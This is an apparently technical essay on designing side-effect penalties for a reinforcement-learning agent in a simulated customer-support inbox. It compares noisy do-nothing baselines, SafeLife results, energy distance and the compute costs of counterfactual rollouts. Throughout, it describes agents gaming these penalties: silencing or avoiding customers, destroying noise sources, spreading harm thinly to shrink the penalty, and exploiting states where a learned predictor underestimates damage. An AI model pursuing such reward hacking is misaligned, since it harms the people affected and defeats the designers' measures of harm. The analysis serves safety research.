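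Sharing the noise makes this bias larger. If the agent leaves the customer alone, the two branches match exactly and the penalty is zero. If it sends even a harmless acknowledgement, the customer's model receives a different prompt, the wording diverges, and the penalty can approach 1.78. Without shared noise, the gap between silence and contact was 0.65.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones such as firing weapons. An environment that reacts wildly to atypical actions is less of a problem, because the agent can do its work without them. But in a support inbox, writing to a customer is a very typical action, and the agent needs it for much of its work.

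Independent draws create the opposite incentive, which is to silence anyone whose behavior is noisy. A predictable outcome can score better than an untouched one, as with the agent that made sure the colleague answered every ticket. In the complaint example, doing nothing has an expected absolute difference of 0.32, while blocking every complaint has one of 0.20. Shared noise removes this incentive, but it gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid people than independent draws do.

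*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) describes an experiment that similarly favoured one predictable outcome. A model learned to imitate a discrete target distribution by minimising the Wasserstein distance between its own distribution and samples from the target. When each comparison used a single sample, the model with the best score put most of its probability on one value instead of matching the target. Training with small samples also produced poor solutions, and the results suggest that larger samples may not guarantee good behaviour.

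Unequal noise can mislead an agent even when every average is correct. In *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, Vivanti (2021) gave 100 simple learners a choice between two arms of a gambling machine. The right arm paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the left arm always paid 0. The learners started out preferring the right arm and gradually explored less at random, but all 100 ended up pulling the left arm.

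According to Vivanti, a run of bad luck can make the noisy arm look worse than the quiet one. The learner then switches to the quiet arm and stops collecting evidence about the noisy one. It doesn't switch back, because the quiet arm never has a similar run of bad luck. In a milder version, where the quiet arm also varied a little, one learner switched to the worse arm at episode 40 and returned at episode 320.

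In the inbox, writing to customers would have noisier rewards than staying silent, so even an unbiased signed penalty might teach the agent to avoid writing. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a toy problem and a learning method that gives recent rewards extra weight. Methods that average over many episodes should be less affected. Vivanti's remedy was to add random noise to the rewards of the less noisy option. Most learners then chose the better option, but the added noise would also slow learning.

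### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) reports the closest experiment to a noisy do-nothing comparison. SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all others stay as they are. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a blue goal area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit.

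Green patterns are fragile and have no effect on the reward. The benchmark is mainly designed to detect the side effect of disturbing them. Some levels also contain spawners, which randomly create yellow cells around themselves. A single spawner makes the whole environment random, so its effect is much like that of a talkative customer.

Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing two distributions:

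1. They let the agent play until time $t$, then let the game continue for 1,000 steps and record every state.
2. They run a copy of the starting state for $t$ steps without the agent, then record the next 1,000 states.
3. For each location and cell type, they calculate the fraction of recorded states in which that type occupies that location. This gives a density map for each branch.
4. They calculate the earth-mover distance between the two maps, which is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other.

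In symbols, the density of cell type $\alpha$ at location $x$ over a set of recorded states $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$\rho_\alpha(x; \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}[s(x) = \alpha]$$

and moving one unit of density by a distance $\Delta x$, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, costs $\tanh(\Delta x/5)$. A small shift is therefore cheap, and a long one costs at most 1. If one map has more density in total, each surplus unit also costs 1.

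This measure has a low noise floor because it averages the recorded states before comparing runs. The distance between two idle runs is exactly zero in a deterministic level, but with spawners it is roughly 10 per cent of the average number of random cells. That distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded states. By that scaling, reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 100,000 states.

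The shortcut of averaging over time assumes ergodicity, which here means that one long run passes through the same mix of states as many separate runs would. The assumption is reasonable in SafeLife, where patterns mostly settle down or keep regrowing, but it would fail in the support inbox, which therefore needs separate idle rollouts. A closed account usually stays closed, so 1,000 later moments from one idle morning would all show the same account status and give no information about the mornings when the customer stayed.

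Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only for testing and trained their agents with a simpler penalty that doesn't require simulating the do-nothing branch. The agent lost $\lambda$ points whenever a cell changed from its starting value and got them back if it restored the cell. The next table shows the results on levels with spawners where the task was to remove red cells. Performance and side effects are fractions of the maximum possible, and episodes ended after about 1,000 steps.

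| Penalty λ | Performance | Episode length | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With no penalty, the yellow score was 0.09, about what two idle runs would show, so the agent did no detectable lasting damage to the random patterns. A penalty of 0.5, meant to prevent side effects, led the agent to wipe out nearly all of the yellow patterns and raised the score to 0.91.

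As with the sushi, a starting-state baseline penalises the agent for changes it did not make. The agent loses points for every yellow cell a spawner creates, and it can stop the losses by destroying the spawner. Wainwright and Eckersley add that these losses come soon after the start of each episode, which discourages the agent from starting new episodes. Consistent with this, the penalised agents stayed almost until the time limit instead of leaving through the exit.

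The damage depended on the task. When the agent had to create cells instead of removing them, penalties of 0.5 and 1.0 left the yellow score at about 0.1, perhaps because that agent had less practice at destroying things. A penalty of 1.5 raised the score to 0.27, but the agent almost never completed its task. In levels without spawners, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ did reduce green side effects, from 0.35 to 0.21 in the creation task and from 0.27 to 0.19 in the removal task, with a modest loss of performance.

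The experiment shows that an agent will silence a random source when this lowers its penalty, but it tested a starting-state baseline, not a noisy do-nothing run. The figures below illustrate what other baselines would reward. They are calculated expected absolute differences for one cell near a spawner that starts out dead and is alive 30 per cent of the time if left alone.

| Baseline | Agent leaves the spawner alone | Agent destroys the spawner |
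|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.30 | 0 |
| One independent idle run | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| One idle run with shared noise | 0 | 0.30 |
| Density averaged over many states, in both branches | About 0 | 0.30 |

An independent idle run would also reward destroying the spawner, though less strongly. This holds for any cell that is alive less than half the time.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later trained agents in SafeLife with a penalty that compares predictions instead of sampled runs. It is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP, and the agent's reward becomes

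$$R(s, a) - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of extra reward functions unrelated to the task, and $Q_i$ is a neural network's prediction of the total reward of type $i$ that the agent could still collect. One extra reward function was enough, and a network derived it from random exploration of the game.

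In levels with spawners, AUP earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39 per cent of that agent's side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. One likely reason for AUP's success is that each $Q_i$ is an average over the spawner's random outcomes, which averages out the randomness before the formula takes an absolute value. A designer could try the same approach in the inbox by training a network to predict, for instance, whether a customer will leave with and without an email.

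However, prediction errors would replace the sampling noise. Turner and colleagues freeze the network before training the agent, so its errors stay the same and running more episodes doesn't average them out. Their side-effect score covers only green cells, so it doesn't show whether AUP spared the yellow ones. In a level without spawners, a strong enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

### Placebo pairs

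A placebo pair puts two idle branches from the same state through exactly the same comparison as a real pair. Its average distance estimates how much penalty arises with no action at all, and the designer can subtract it:

$$d(Y_{\text{act}}, Y_{\text{idle}}) - d(Y'_{\text{idle}}, Y''_{\text{idle}})$$

The three idle runs are separate, and the placebo pair must be coupled in the same way as the real pair. With this correction, an agent that does nothing scores zero on average, which makes the reported figures much easier to interpret.

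The correction helps less with training, because the placebo distance doesn't depend on the agent's action, so subtracting it from every action's penalty cannot change their order. In the complaint example, the placebo distance is 0.32, so the corrected penalty is 0 for doing nothing and −0.12 for blocking all complaints. Blocking still scores better, and its negative penalty now looks like credit.

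Subtracting a placebo can change the agent's behaviour when the agent influences which placebo applies. If the designer compares branches at every step, subtracting a placebo at every step removes the agent's reason to finish early. With a stepwise baseline, using a separate placebo for each state stops the agent from gaining by moving to states where little happens.

Because the agent does nothing in either branch of a placebo pair, these pairs cannot reveal user drift, the bias that appears when an email leads the model to play a different kind of customer. They also cannot reveal the extra noise that follows an email. To detect that noise, the designer has to compare two branches in which the agent acts.

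### Subtracting the noise within each branch

The energy distance subtracts both kinds of noise. *An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics* (2017) gives the definition

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}|A - I| - \mathbb{E}|A - A'| - \mathbb{E}|I - I'|$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are the outcomes of two independent acting runs, and $I$ and $I'$ are the outcomes of two independent idle runs. The result is zero when the acting and idle distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$ in the acting branch and $p$ in the idle branch, the formula simplifies to $2(q-p)^2$. The table applies it to the complaint example.

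| Agent's behaviour | Chance of a complaint | Average distance, independent draws | After subtracting a placebo | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks all complaints | 0 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Provokes the customer | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Doing nothing now has the lowest penalty, so the agent no longer has a reason to silence the customer. The term $\mathbb{E}|A - A'|$, the expected distance between two runs in which the agent acts, makes the difference because it changes with the agent's behaviour. The energy distance also works for a ticket that the colleague answers half the time by default. For that ticket, the ordinary distance with independent draws was 0.5 whatever the agent did.

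The energy distance reduces the bias against conversations but doesn't remove it. When an email doubles the standard deviation of the colleague's hours but leaves the average unchanged, the energy distance is about 0.18, compared with the earlier gap of 0.65. The remaining penalty reflects a real effect of the agent's action, which made the outcome less predictable. The designer has to decide whether that should count as a side effect.

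Lindner and colleagues recommended a similar comparison of probabilities in 2021, and knew of no penalty that used one. SafeLife's test measure compares averaged densities, but Wainwright and Eckersley did not use it for training.

To estimate the energy distance without bias, the designer needs at least two acting runs and two idle runs:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{|A_1 - I_1| + |A_1 - I_2| + |A_2 - I_1| + |A_2 - I_2|}{2} - |A_1 - A_2| - |I_1 - I_2|$$

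This estimate is sometimes negative. *Energy distance and kernel mean embedding for two sample survival test* (2019) notes that statisticians usually prefer a biased version that is never negative, while machine-learning researchers tend to use the unbiased version with related measures. The unbiased version is better for a side-effect penalty, but the negative values need to stay in. Replacing them with zero would again make the average penalty positive even when the agent has no effect.

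The formula also assumes independent draws, so it subtracts too much if noise is shared between the branches but independent within them. Because the penalty grows with the square of the effect, an agent can reduce it by spreading the harm across more people. Raising one customer's chance of complaining by 10 percentage points gives an energy distance of 0.02, while raising ten customers' chances by 1 point each gives a total of 0.002, even though the expected number of extra complaints is the same.

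Brain-imaging researchers have a related correction that does allow shared noise. They compare patterns of brain activity recorded under two conditions, and noise makes the patterns look different even when they aren't. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, explain that squaring a noisy difference squares its noise too, which always adds to the result. The remedy is to measure the difference twice, independently, and multiply the two measurements:

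$$(\delta + \epsilon_A)(\delta + \epsilon_B)$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are independent errors that average zero. Every term containing an error therefore also averages zero, and the average product is exactly $\delta^2$. In the inbox, each measurement would come from its own pair of branches. The two branches in a pair may share noise as long as the two pairs are independent of each other.

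The drawback is a large variance. If both errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the product is $2\delta^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$. For the customer who closes their account with probability 0.35 if the agent acts and 0.30 if it doesn't, the average product is 0.0025, but its standard deviation works out to 0.44 with independent draws and 0.05 with the best shared noise. The estimate is therefore right on average but nearly useless for a single episode.

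Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that this product equals the average squared distance between conditions minus the average squared distance within them, where each distance is between a measurement in one set and a measurement in the other. It therefore removes noise much as the energy distance does, but it responds only to a change in the average. For example, an email that makes the colleague's hours less predictable without changing their average has an expected penalty of zero.

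Including distances between conditions within the same set also reduces the variance a little, but this is valid only if noise is as unrelated within a set as between sets. Sharing noise within each pair breaks that condition, so a designer who does so should keep to the original formula.

The choice of distance also matters. Caplette and Lippé explain that subtraction can't fully remove the bias from correlation distances, because noise pulls every correlation towards zero. They got more accurate results by averaging the measurements before calculating a few correlations than by averaging many noisy correlations. A designer who compares customers' emails by the similarity of their numerical representations may well face the same problem.

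Forcing estimates into a fixed range can also hide noise. An older version of the correlation distance sometimes produced values above 2, the maximum for an ordinary correlation distance, and researchers usually replaced these with 2. This made the measure look more repeatable, but much of the agreement between sessions came from their values being capped at 2.

### Thresholds and narrower penalties

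Another approach is to ignore any difference that chance could easily have produced. The designer runs many placebo pairs, finds the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed, and penalises the agent only for differences above it. With several runs of each kind, a permutation test can set the cut-off instead. It shuffles the labels "acting" and "idle" among the runs, recalculates the distance each time, and checks how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. *Energy distance and kernel mean embedding for two sample survival test* describes permutation testing as usual practice for energy distances. With a symmetric distance, the test needs at least four runs of each kind to reach the 5 per cent level, because three of each allow only ten distinct splits.

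For 50 fields, the designer can keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 per cent by putting all the fields on a common scale, recording the largest difference in each placebo pair, and setting a single cut-off that 5 per cent of the pairs exceed. This also accounts for fields that change together. Separate cut-offs are harder to calibrate, because each field would need a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and 1,000 placebo pairs would contain only about one false alarm per field.

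A threshold based on idle runs still penalises the agent for conversations. In the example of the colleague's hours, a threshold that gives false alarms for 5 per cent of idle pairs gives them about 21 per cent of the time once the agent writes to the customer, even though the email doesn't change the average. Thresholds are also useless for a single yes-or-no record. If two idle runs differ on it more than 5 per cent of the time, no difference is large enough to count.

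The more serious drawback is that a threshold leaves small damage unpenalized. An agent that raises every customer's chance of leaving by a few percentage points may never cross the threshold in any one comparison, in which case training won't correct it.

Checking fewer fields avoids some of these problems. If the agent can affect only 5 of the 50, checking those alone lowers the chance of a false alarm from 92 to 23 per cent. But it is hard to know which fields the agent can affect. An email about one ticket can delay a colleague, who then answers another customer late. If the designer has excluded that customer's records from the check, the agent receives no penalty for harm there, and it may therefore learn to act through the colleague.

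The designer should choose the fields before the run and use the same ones whatever the agent does. If the designer checks only the customers that the agent contacted, an agent that contacts nobody faces no checks, which gives it one more reason to avoid people. The designer should also choose the fields based on what the agent can reach, not on which records the designer cares about. Wainwright and Eckersley would consider it cheating to train a SafeLife agent with a penalty for green cells alone, because the aim is to prevent side effects that nobody thought to list.

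Coarser fields are a compromise. A weekly count of complaints is less noisy, relative to its size, than each customer's record. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, accept that very fine detail can lead an agent to act on irrelevant differences. But they warn that an environment can be chaotic enough for the disturbance to appear in coarse measures too, and that a more capable agent may come to represent the world in finer detail than its designer intended.

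## What the baseline rollouts cost in compute

A do-nothing comparison adds simulated steps to training, and each added step costs money. If a designer forks an episode $k$ times, runs $n$ idle branches from each fork, and lets each branch run for $\bar{h}$ steps on average, the extra cost per episode is

$$C_{\text{extra}} = k\,n\,\big(c_{\text{fork}} + \bar{h}\,(c_{\text{actors}} + c_{\text{box}})\big)$$

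Here $c_{\text{fork}}$ is the compute needed to copy the environment once, and $c_{\text{actors}}$ and $c_{\text{box}}$ are the compute used per step by the language-model actors and the sandbox. The formula has no term for the agent because the agent's model never runs in an idle branch. The customer's and the colleague's models still run, and the colleague's may use more compute than in the acting branch because the colleague also has to handle the tickets that the agent leaves alone.

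The next table applies the first part of the formula, $k\,n\,\bar{h}$, to an episode of 40 steps.

| Idle runs | Forks | Samples per fork | Average length | Added steps | Multiple of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1 | 4 | 40 | 160 | 4 |
| From every step to the end | 40 | 4 | 19.5 | 3,120 | 78 |
| From every step, for at most five steps | 40 | 4 | 4.6 | 740 | 18.5 |
| From four selected steps to the end | 4 | 1 | about 20 | about 80 | about 2 |

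The second row is so large because 39 steps remain after the agent's first step, 38 after its second, and so on. Sampling each of these continuations once takes 780 steps. The total grows with the square of the episode's length. For a 400-step episode, the multiple would be 798.

Sharing idle runs between comparisons nearly halves the compute that a stepwise comparison needs. To judge the agent's tenth action, it needs idle runs that start just before that action and idle runs that start just after it. The runs that start after the tenth action also start before the eleventh, so each set can be used in two comparisons. Only the first action needs an additional set, which covers the 160 steps from the start.

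### What the simulated people cost

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept one agent fixed on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the user. That model cost between $0.0063 and $0.1841 per episode. The table below multiplies three of these costs by the multiples above for a training run of 24,000 episodes, assuming that an idle step costs as much as an ordinary one.

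| Model playing the user | Price per episode | From the start | From every step to the end | From four selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.0063 | $600 | $11,800 | $300 |
| Gemma-31B | $0.0175 | $1,700 | $32,800 | $840 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.1841 | $17,700 | $344,600 | $8,800 |

These amounts cover a single customer. The support inbox also has a colleague, other customers, and possibly a service that a language model plays.

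Most of the money is spent on input tokens. The Gemma-31B user processed about 43,700 input tokens per episode and generated about 460, because each request contains the conversation so far. Late steps therefore cost more than early ones, and stepwise idle runs consist mostly of late steps. If the cost of a step were proportional to its step number, the multiple of 78 would become 104.

Caching can lower the cost, because some providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, lists prices for GPT-5.6 Luna of $0.20 per million new input tokens and $0.02 per million cached ones. All the idle branches from one fork begin with the same history, so the provider can charge full price for that history in the first branch and a tenth of the price for most of it in the others.

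### Storing idle runs

Idle runs from the start of an episode contain none of the agent's choices, so changes to its policy during training don't affect them. The do-nothing policy and the starting state stay the same, so a designer can do these runs once and keep the results.

Suppose training uses 1,000 starting mornings and 24,000 episodes, so each morning is used 24 times. Four new idle runs per episode would take 3.84 million steps. Sixteen stored idle runs per morning would take 640,000 steps, a sixth as many, and each episode could use all sixteen runs for its morning.

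The store has to be fairly large because its errors persist throughout training. If a customer complains in 20 per cent of idle runs, a store of four runs per morning would contain no complaint for 41 per cent of mornings, and the agent would seem to cause every complaint it met on those mornings. With sixteen runs, the figure falls to about 3 per cent. Shared noise complicates storage, because the designer must save each idle run's random draws and reuse them when the agent acts. The agent then meets only sixteen sets of draws for each morning and might learn to exploit them.

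Stepwise idle runs start from states that the agent's actions produced. A stored run stays valid if the agent returns to exactly the same state, which happens often in a small grid world. In the inbox, one different word in an email makes a new state, so a stored stepwise run would rarely be reused, even if the policy stopped changing.

Several events can make a store of idle runs from the start invalid:

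- A provider updates a model that plays one of the actors.
- The designer edits an actor's instructions, a service, or the rule that moves idle branches forward.
- The designer changes the starting states, or makes episodes longer than the stored runs.
- An actor changes during training, for example because the colleague remembers earlier episodes with the agent.

Stored runs can still be used after the penalty changes, provided they include the full records at each step and not just a score. To detect the other changes, the designer can repeat a few stored runs now and then. Hosted models do not repeat themselves exactly, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for tracing why agents fail, reports how often replayed actions match the originals. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did repeat exactly, so any mismatch with such a model would suggest that something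 had changed. With a hosted model, the designer has to check whether the new runs differ from the stored ones by more than idle runs usually differ from each other.

### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

The fullest published accounts of forking costs come from software repair. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train a language model to fix bugs in real programs. A run earns 1 if the final code passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. A single score for up to 50 actions says little about which of them mattered, so their method, CRR, forks some runs partway through:

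1. The agent makes eight attempts at a bug.
2. A selector picks up to four steps from each attempt.
3. The system restores the state before each selected step, and the agent takes a different action there.
4. The agent carries on from that action until the new branch ends.
5. Training credits the original action with the original run's score minus the new branch's score.
6. Steps that the selector skipped get the usual credit, which is the run's score minus the average score of the group.

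In one example, the agent read a test file at its third turn and later fixed the bug. In the fork, it read the documentation instead and failed, so the third turn received a credit of 1 − 0 = 1.

CRR compares an action with an alternative action, never with inaction, so the agent's model has to run in every branch. A do-nothing run from the start would be of no use here because nobody else is working on the bug, so it would always score 0. Only the compute needed for forking and the effect of imperfect copies carry over to the inbox.

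Li and colleagues call a sandbox forkable at horizon $h$ if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions leads to the same distribution of outcomes from a restored copy as from the original state. Individual outcomes can still differ by chance, so an inbox with language-model users could meet the definition if the saved state includes everything that affects those users.

The main proof is stricter and assumes a deterministic sandbox. It shows that for a step fixed in advance, the average credit equals the value of the agent's action minus the average value of the alternatives. The argument should also work in a random environment for a signed difference like this one, because the averages can include the environment's randomness. The actual selector, however, uses the whole run to choose a step, so training gives some steps extra weight.

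The selector scores each step by

$$\text{score}(t) = \mathcal{H}_t\,\big(1 + 0.6 \cdot \text{type}(a_t)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_t$, the entropy, measures how undecided the model was about its action. The type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. The selector ignores steps with an entropy of 0.4 or less and takes the four highest scores among the rest. In the inbox, reading a ticket would presumably score 0 and issuing a refund 1.

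### What the extra compute bought

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 24,000 attempts with each method. GRPO, the standard method, gives every step in an attempt the same credit. SWE-TRACE adds a learned model that scores intermediate steps. The table's unit is one hour on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| | GRPO | SWE-TRACE | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attempts (hours) | 164 | 164 | 164 |
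| Forks or scoring (hours) | 0 | 45 | 133 |
| Learning updates (hours) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total (hours) | 188 | 233 | 321 |
| Bugs fixed in SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.7% |

CRR used 71 per cent more compute than GRPO, so GRPO was also run for as long as CRR, 40 hours on eight processors. It finished 37,824 attempts and reached 36.7 per cent. The extra 13,824 attempts added 0.3 points, so forking looks like a much better use of the additional compute.

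The forked branches were short. If every attempt used all four forks, a branch averaged about 440 tokens, compared with 3,200 for a full attempt, so the forks added about 55% more text. In a timed batch of 64 attempts, making the copies took 36.2 seconds and running them took 28.1. Running would take longer than copying in a sandbox that saves and restores in milliseconds, or for branches in which simulated people spend hours writing emails.

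CRR's advantage depends on replay taking little compute. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues gave each method 48 processor-hours and counted more compute against CRR for saving, restoring and replaying.

| Replay cost | Attempts completed by CRR | Bugs fixed, CRR | Bugs fixed, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | about 6,000 | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Doubled | about 4,312 | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Quadrupled | about 2,760 | 33.2% | 33.4% |

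The advantage disappears when the baseline rollouts use somewhere between two and four times the measured compute. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact point is uncertain. Adding language-model customers and colleagues to the replayed part could easily push compute past that point.

Li and colleagues also measured whether an attempt and its fork tend to succeed together. They grouped pairs by task, by how far into the attempt the fork came, and by how the attempt began. The average covariance within groups rose from 0.044 early in training to 0.128 at the end. They don't claim that this proves a reduction in variance, and it probably doesn't. If the agent fixes a bug half the time and the comparison group is eight independent attempts, including the one being scored, CRR has the lower variance only when the covariance exceeds 0.141 (calculated from their formula), which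 the average never did.

This covariance arises because both continuations start from the same saved state, and some saved states are more promising than others. The continuations therefore tend to succeed together, even though they make their random choices independently after the fork. Given the saved state, two idle branches with independent draws would have no covariance.

In the replay-noise experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the output of a fraction of the replayed steps with output drawn at random from recorded reruns.

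| Steps with replaced output | One fork sample | Average of two fork samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

At 10 per cent noise, CRR with one sample lost half of its 2.8-point lead over GRPO. A second sample recovered 0.6 points but doubled the number of forks per attempt. The noise moved the average credit by no more than 0.02, so it acted mostly as random error, which averaging can reduce. This is a mild test because nine in ten steps still replayed perfectly, whereas in an inbox nearly every email from a simulated customer is newly sampled. Averaging also does not help if the copies are all wrong in the same direction, as they would be if the restored customers had no record of their complaints.

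### What a rerun filter would leave of the inbox

CRR can rely on near-perfect replay because Li and colleagues removed tasks whose test results varied between runs. They ran the known correct fix for each bug three times, in separate sandboxes and with different random seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if every test gave the same result each time. They discarded 6.8 per cent of the candidates from one collection and 9.4 per cent from another, leaving 3,472 tasks. In the first collection, most of the discarded tasks depended on details such as the order in which a program lists the members of a set, or an unstated time zone.

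Li and colleagues also froze external dependencies. Installation commands fetch packages from a private copy that never changes. If a task's tests call a website, the system replays the response it recorded during the correct fix, and the task is excluded if a request doesn't match. In the inbox, the nearest equivalent to frozen packages is a local model with fixed weights and software. The recorded responses have no good equivalent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a prepared list of answers is insufficient when the agent asks different questions, and an agent in training is unlikely to write to a customer in the same words twice.

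How many inbox scenarios would survive three reruns depends on what has to match. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, three runs fail to agree with probability

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

which is one and a half times the rate at which two runs disagree. The identical runs by Huang and colleagues disagreed on 8.0 to 25.7 per cent of tasks, so the filter would discard about 12 to 39 per cent of them.

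All of a morning's many records would have to match, though. As a rough comparison, the coding projects in *WatchPoint* contain about 20 tasks each, and 27 of the 50 projects ended with a different score on a second run, although only 11.5 per cent of tasks changed. If the filter compared the text of the emails, almost nothing would pass. According to *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark with simulated users, small disturbances grow over a conversation until whole runs diverge, even at temperature 0.

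The filter would also let the wrong scenarios through. A ticket that the colleague answers half the time would pass one time in four by chance. An idle customer may behave identically three times and still react unpredictably to an email. CRR's filter has a similar gap, since it tests only the correct fix and none of the agent's mistakes. The most serious problem is that predictable customers are the most likely to pass. An agent trained with them would get little practice with customers who might or might not close their accounts, whom a side-effect penalty is supposed to protect.

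### Economies and their biases

The easiest way to save compute is to fork less often. CRR gained 2.2 points with one fork per attempt, 5.3 with four and 5.6 with sixteen. Spreading the forks out also seems to help. CRR fixed 36.2 per cent of bugs with four forks at different steps, compared with 35.8 per cent with two alternatives at each of two steps and 35.0 per cent with four alternatives at one step. The last arrangement did give the cleanest signal at the step it covered. These results again come from single training runs.

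CRR's selector would be a poor choice for a side-effect penalty because it skips any action the agent is sure about. If an agent had learned to refuse every refund with high confidence, its refusals would never be compared with the baseline. A designer could instead pick four of the 40 steps at random and multiply the resulting penalties by ten. The total is right on average but very noisy. If a single step does one point of damage and the other steps do none, the episode's penalty is 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 3.

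Another way to save compute is to compare runs only in certain episodes. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) fork each run once and force the model to use a tool, such as a calculator, at a point where it was already likely to mention one. Training uses the difference in reward only when every ordinary run in the group has failed. That suits their aim of getting the model to try its tools. Under the same rule, a side-effect penalty would not penalize an agent that completed its task while driving customers away.

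Stopping each idle run after five steps reduces the added steps from 3,120 to 740. The penalty then misses damage that takes longer than five steps to appear, so training will favour actions whose damage arrives late over equally harmful actions whose damage arrives early. The designer can check for this by letting a few randomly chosen runs continue to the end.

Using a cheaper user model saves money at every step, but it may change how the simulated user behaves. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the same agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. They ran each task once per user model, so chance explains some of that range, but probably not most of it. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing the user model shifted an agent's success rate by nearly 9 points. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistants did about 17 per cent worse with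 a small model trained to imitate users than with GPT models told to act as users.

Other benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of user model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), one agent's two scores had standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points across user models, and *BizAgentBench* (2026) also reports a small spread. All these figures measure how often an agent completes its task, but an idle branch depends on what a simulated customer does when nobody replies, which none of them measures.

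Price is also a weak guide to quality. Jain and Sandhu checked whether each simulated user followed its private instructions. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 75 per cent of episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini, at more than twice the price, did so in 60 per cent. Gemma-31B did so in 84.5 per cent, more often than Sonnet 4.6, which costs about ten times as much. *ARGUS* (2026) found that prompted simulators that keep track of the user's state cost considerably more than simpler ones, because each request must include that state. Training the simulator removed much of the extra cost.

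The same model should play the simulated people in both branches. If a model that needs less compute played them only in the idle branch, any difference between the two models would be attributed to the agent, and a 15-point difference would obscure a 5-point effect. Using one such model in both branches removes errors that are equally large in each, at least from a signed difference. But some errors occur mainly when the simulated users have someone to talk to, and these don't fully cancel. The most common fault Jain and Sandhu found was that users volunteered information before anyone asked. In successful episodes, this saved the agent about one tool call but hardly changed its score. A user whom everyone ignores in the idle branch can't make this error, so its effect remains in the difference between branches.

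For a signed difference, a few expensive pairs can correct many cheap ones:

$$\hat{D} = \overline{D}_{\text{cheap}} + \overline{(D_{\text{good}} - D_{\text{cheap}})}$$

The first average covers many pairs of branches run with the cheap model. The second covers a small set of situations in which the designer runs both models. The resulting estimate is correct on average for the better model, and it saves money if the differences between branches tend to rise and fall together in the two models.

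Scripted users take almost no compute, but they are of little use once events leave the script. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tested a simulator that replays a real user's messages to a coding agent. When the agent departed from the recorded session, no scripted message fitted, and the simulator mostly accepted what the agent had done or told it to continue. Simulated customers that behaved this way would hardly ever complain in either branch, so a side-effect penalty would register very little harm.

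A learned baseline replaces the idle runs with predictions. SWE-TRACE's learned scorer used about a third as much compute as CRR's forks and achieved half of CRR's gain over GRPO, a reasonable trade-off. A learned baseline is riskier for a side-effect penalty, because the predictor learns from states that earlier versions of the agent reached. As the agent changes, it moves into states where the predictions are less reliable, and training rewards it for finding those where the predictor underestimates the damage. The designer still needs some real idle runs, at randomly chosen steps, to detect these errors.
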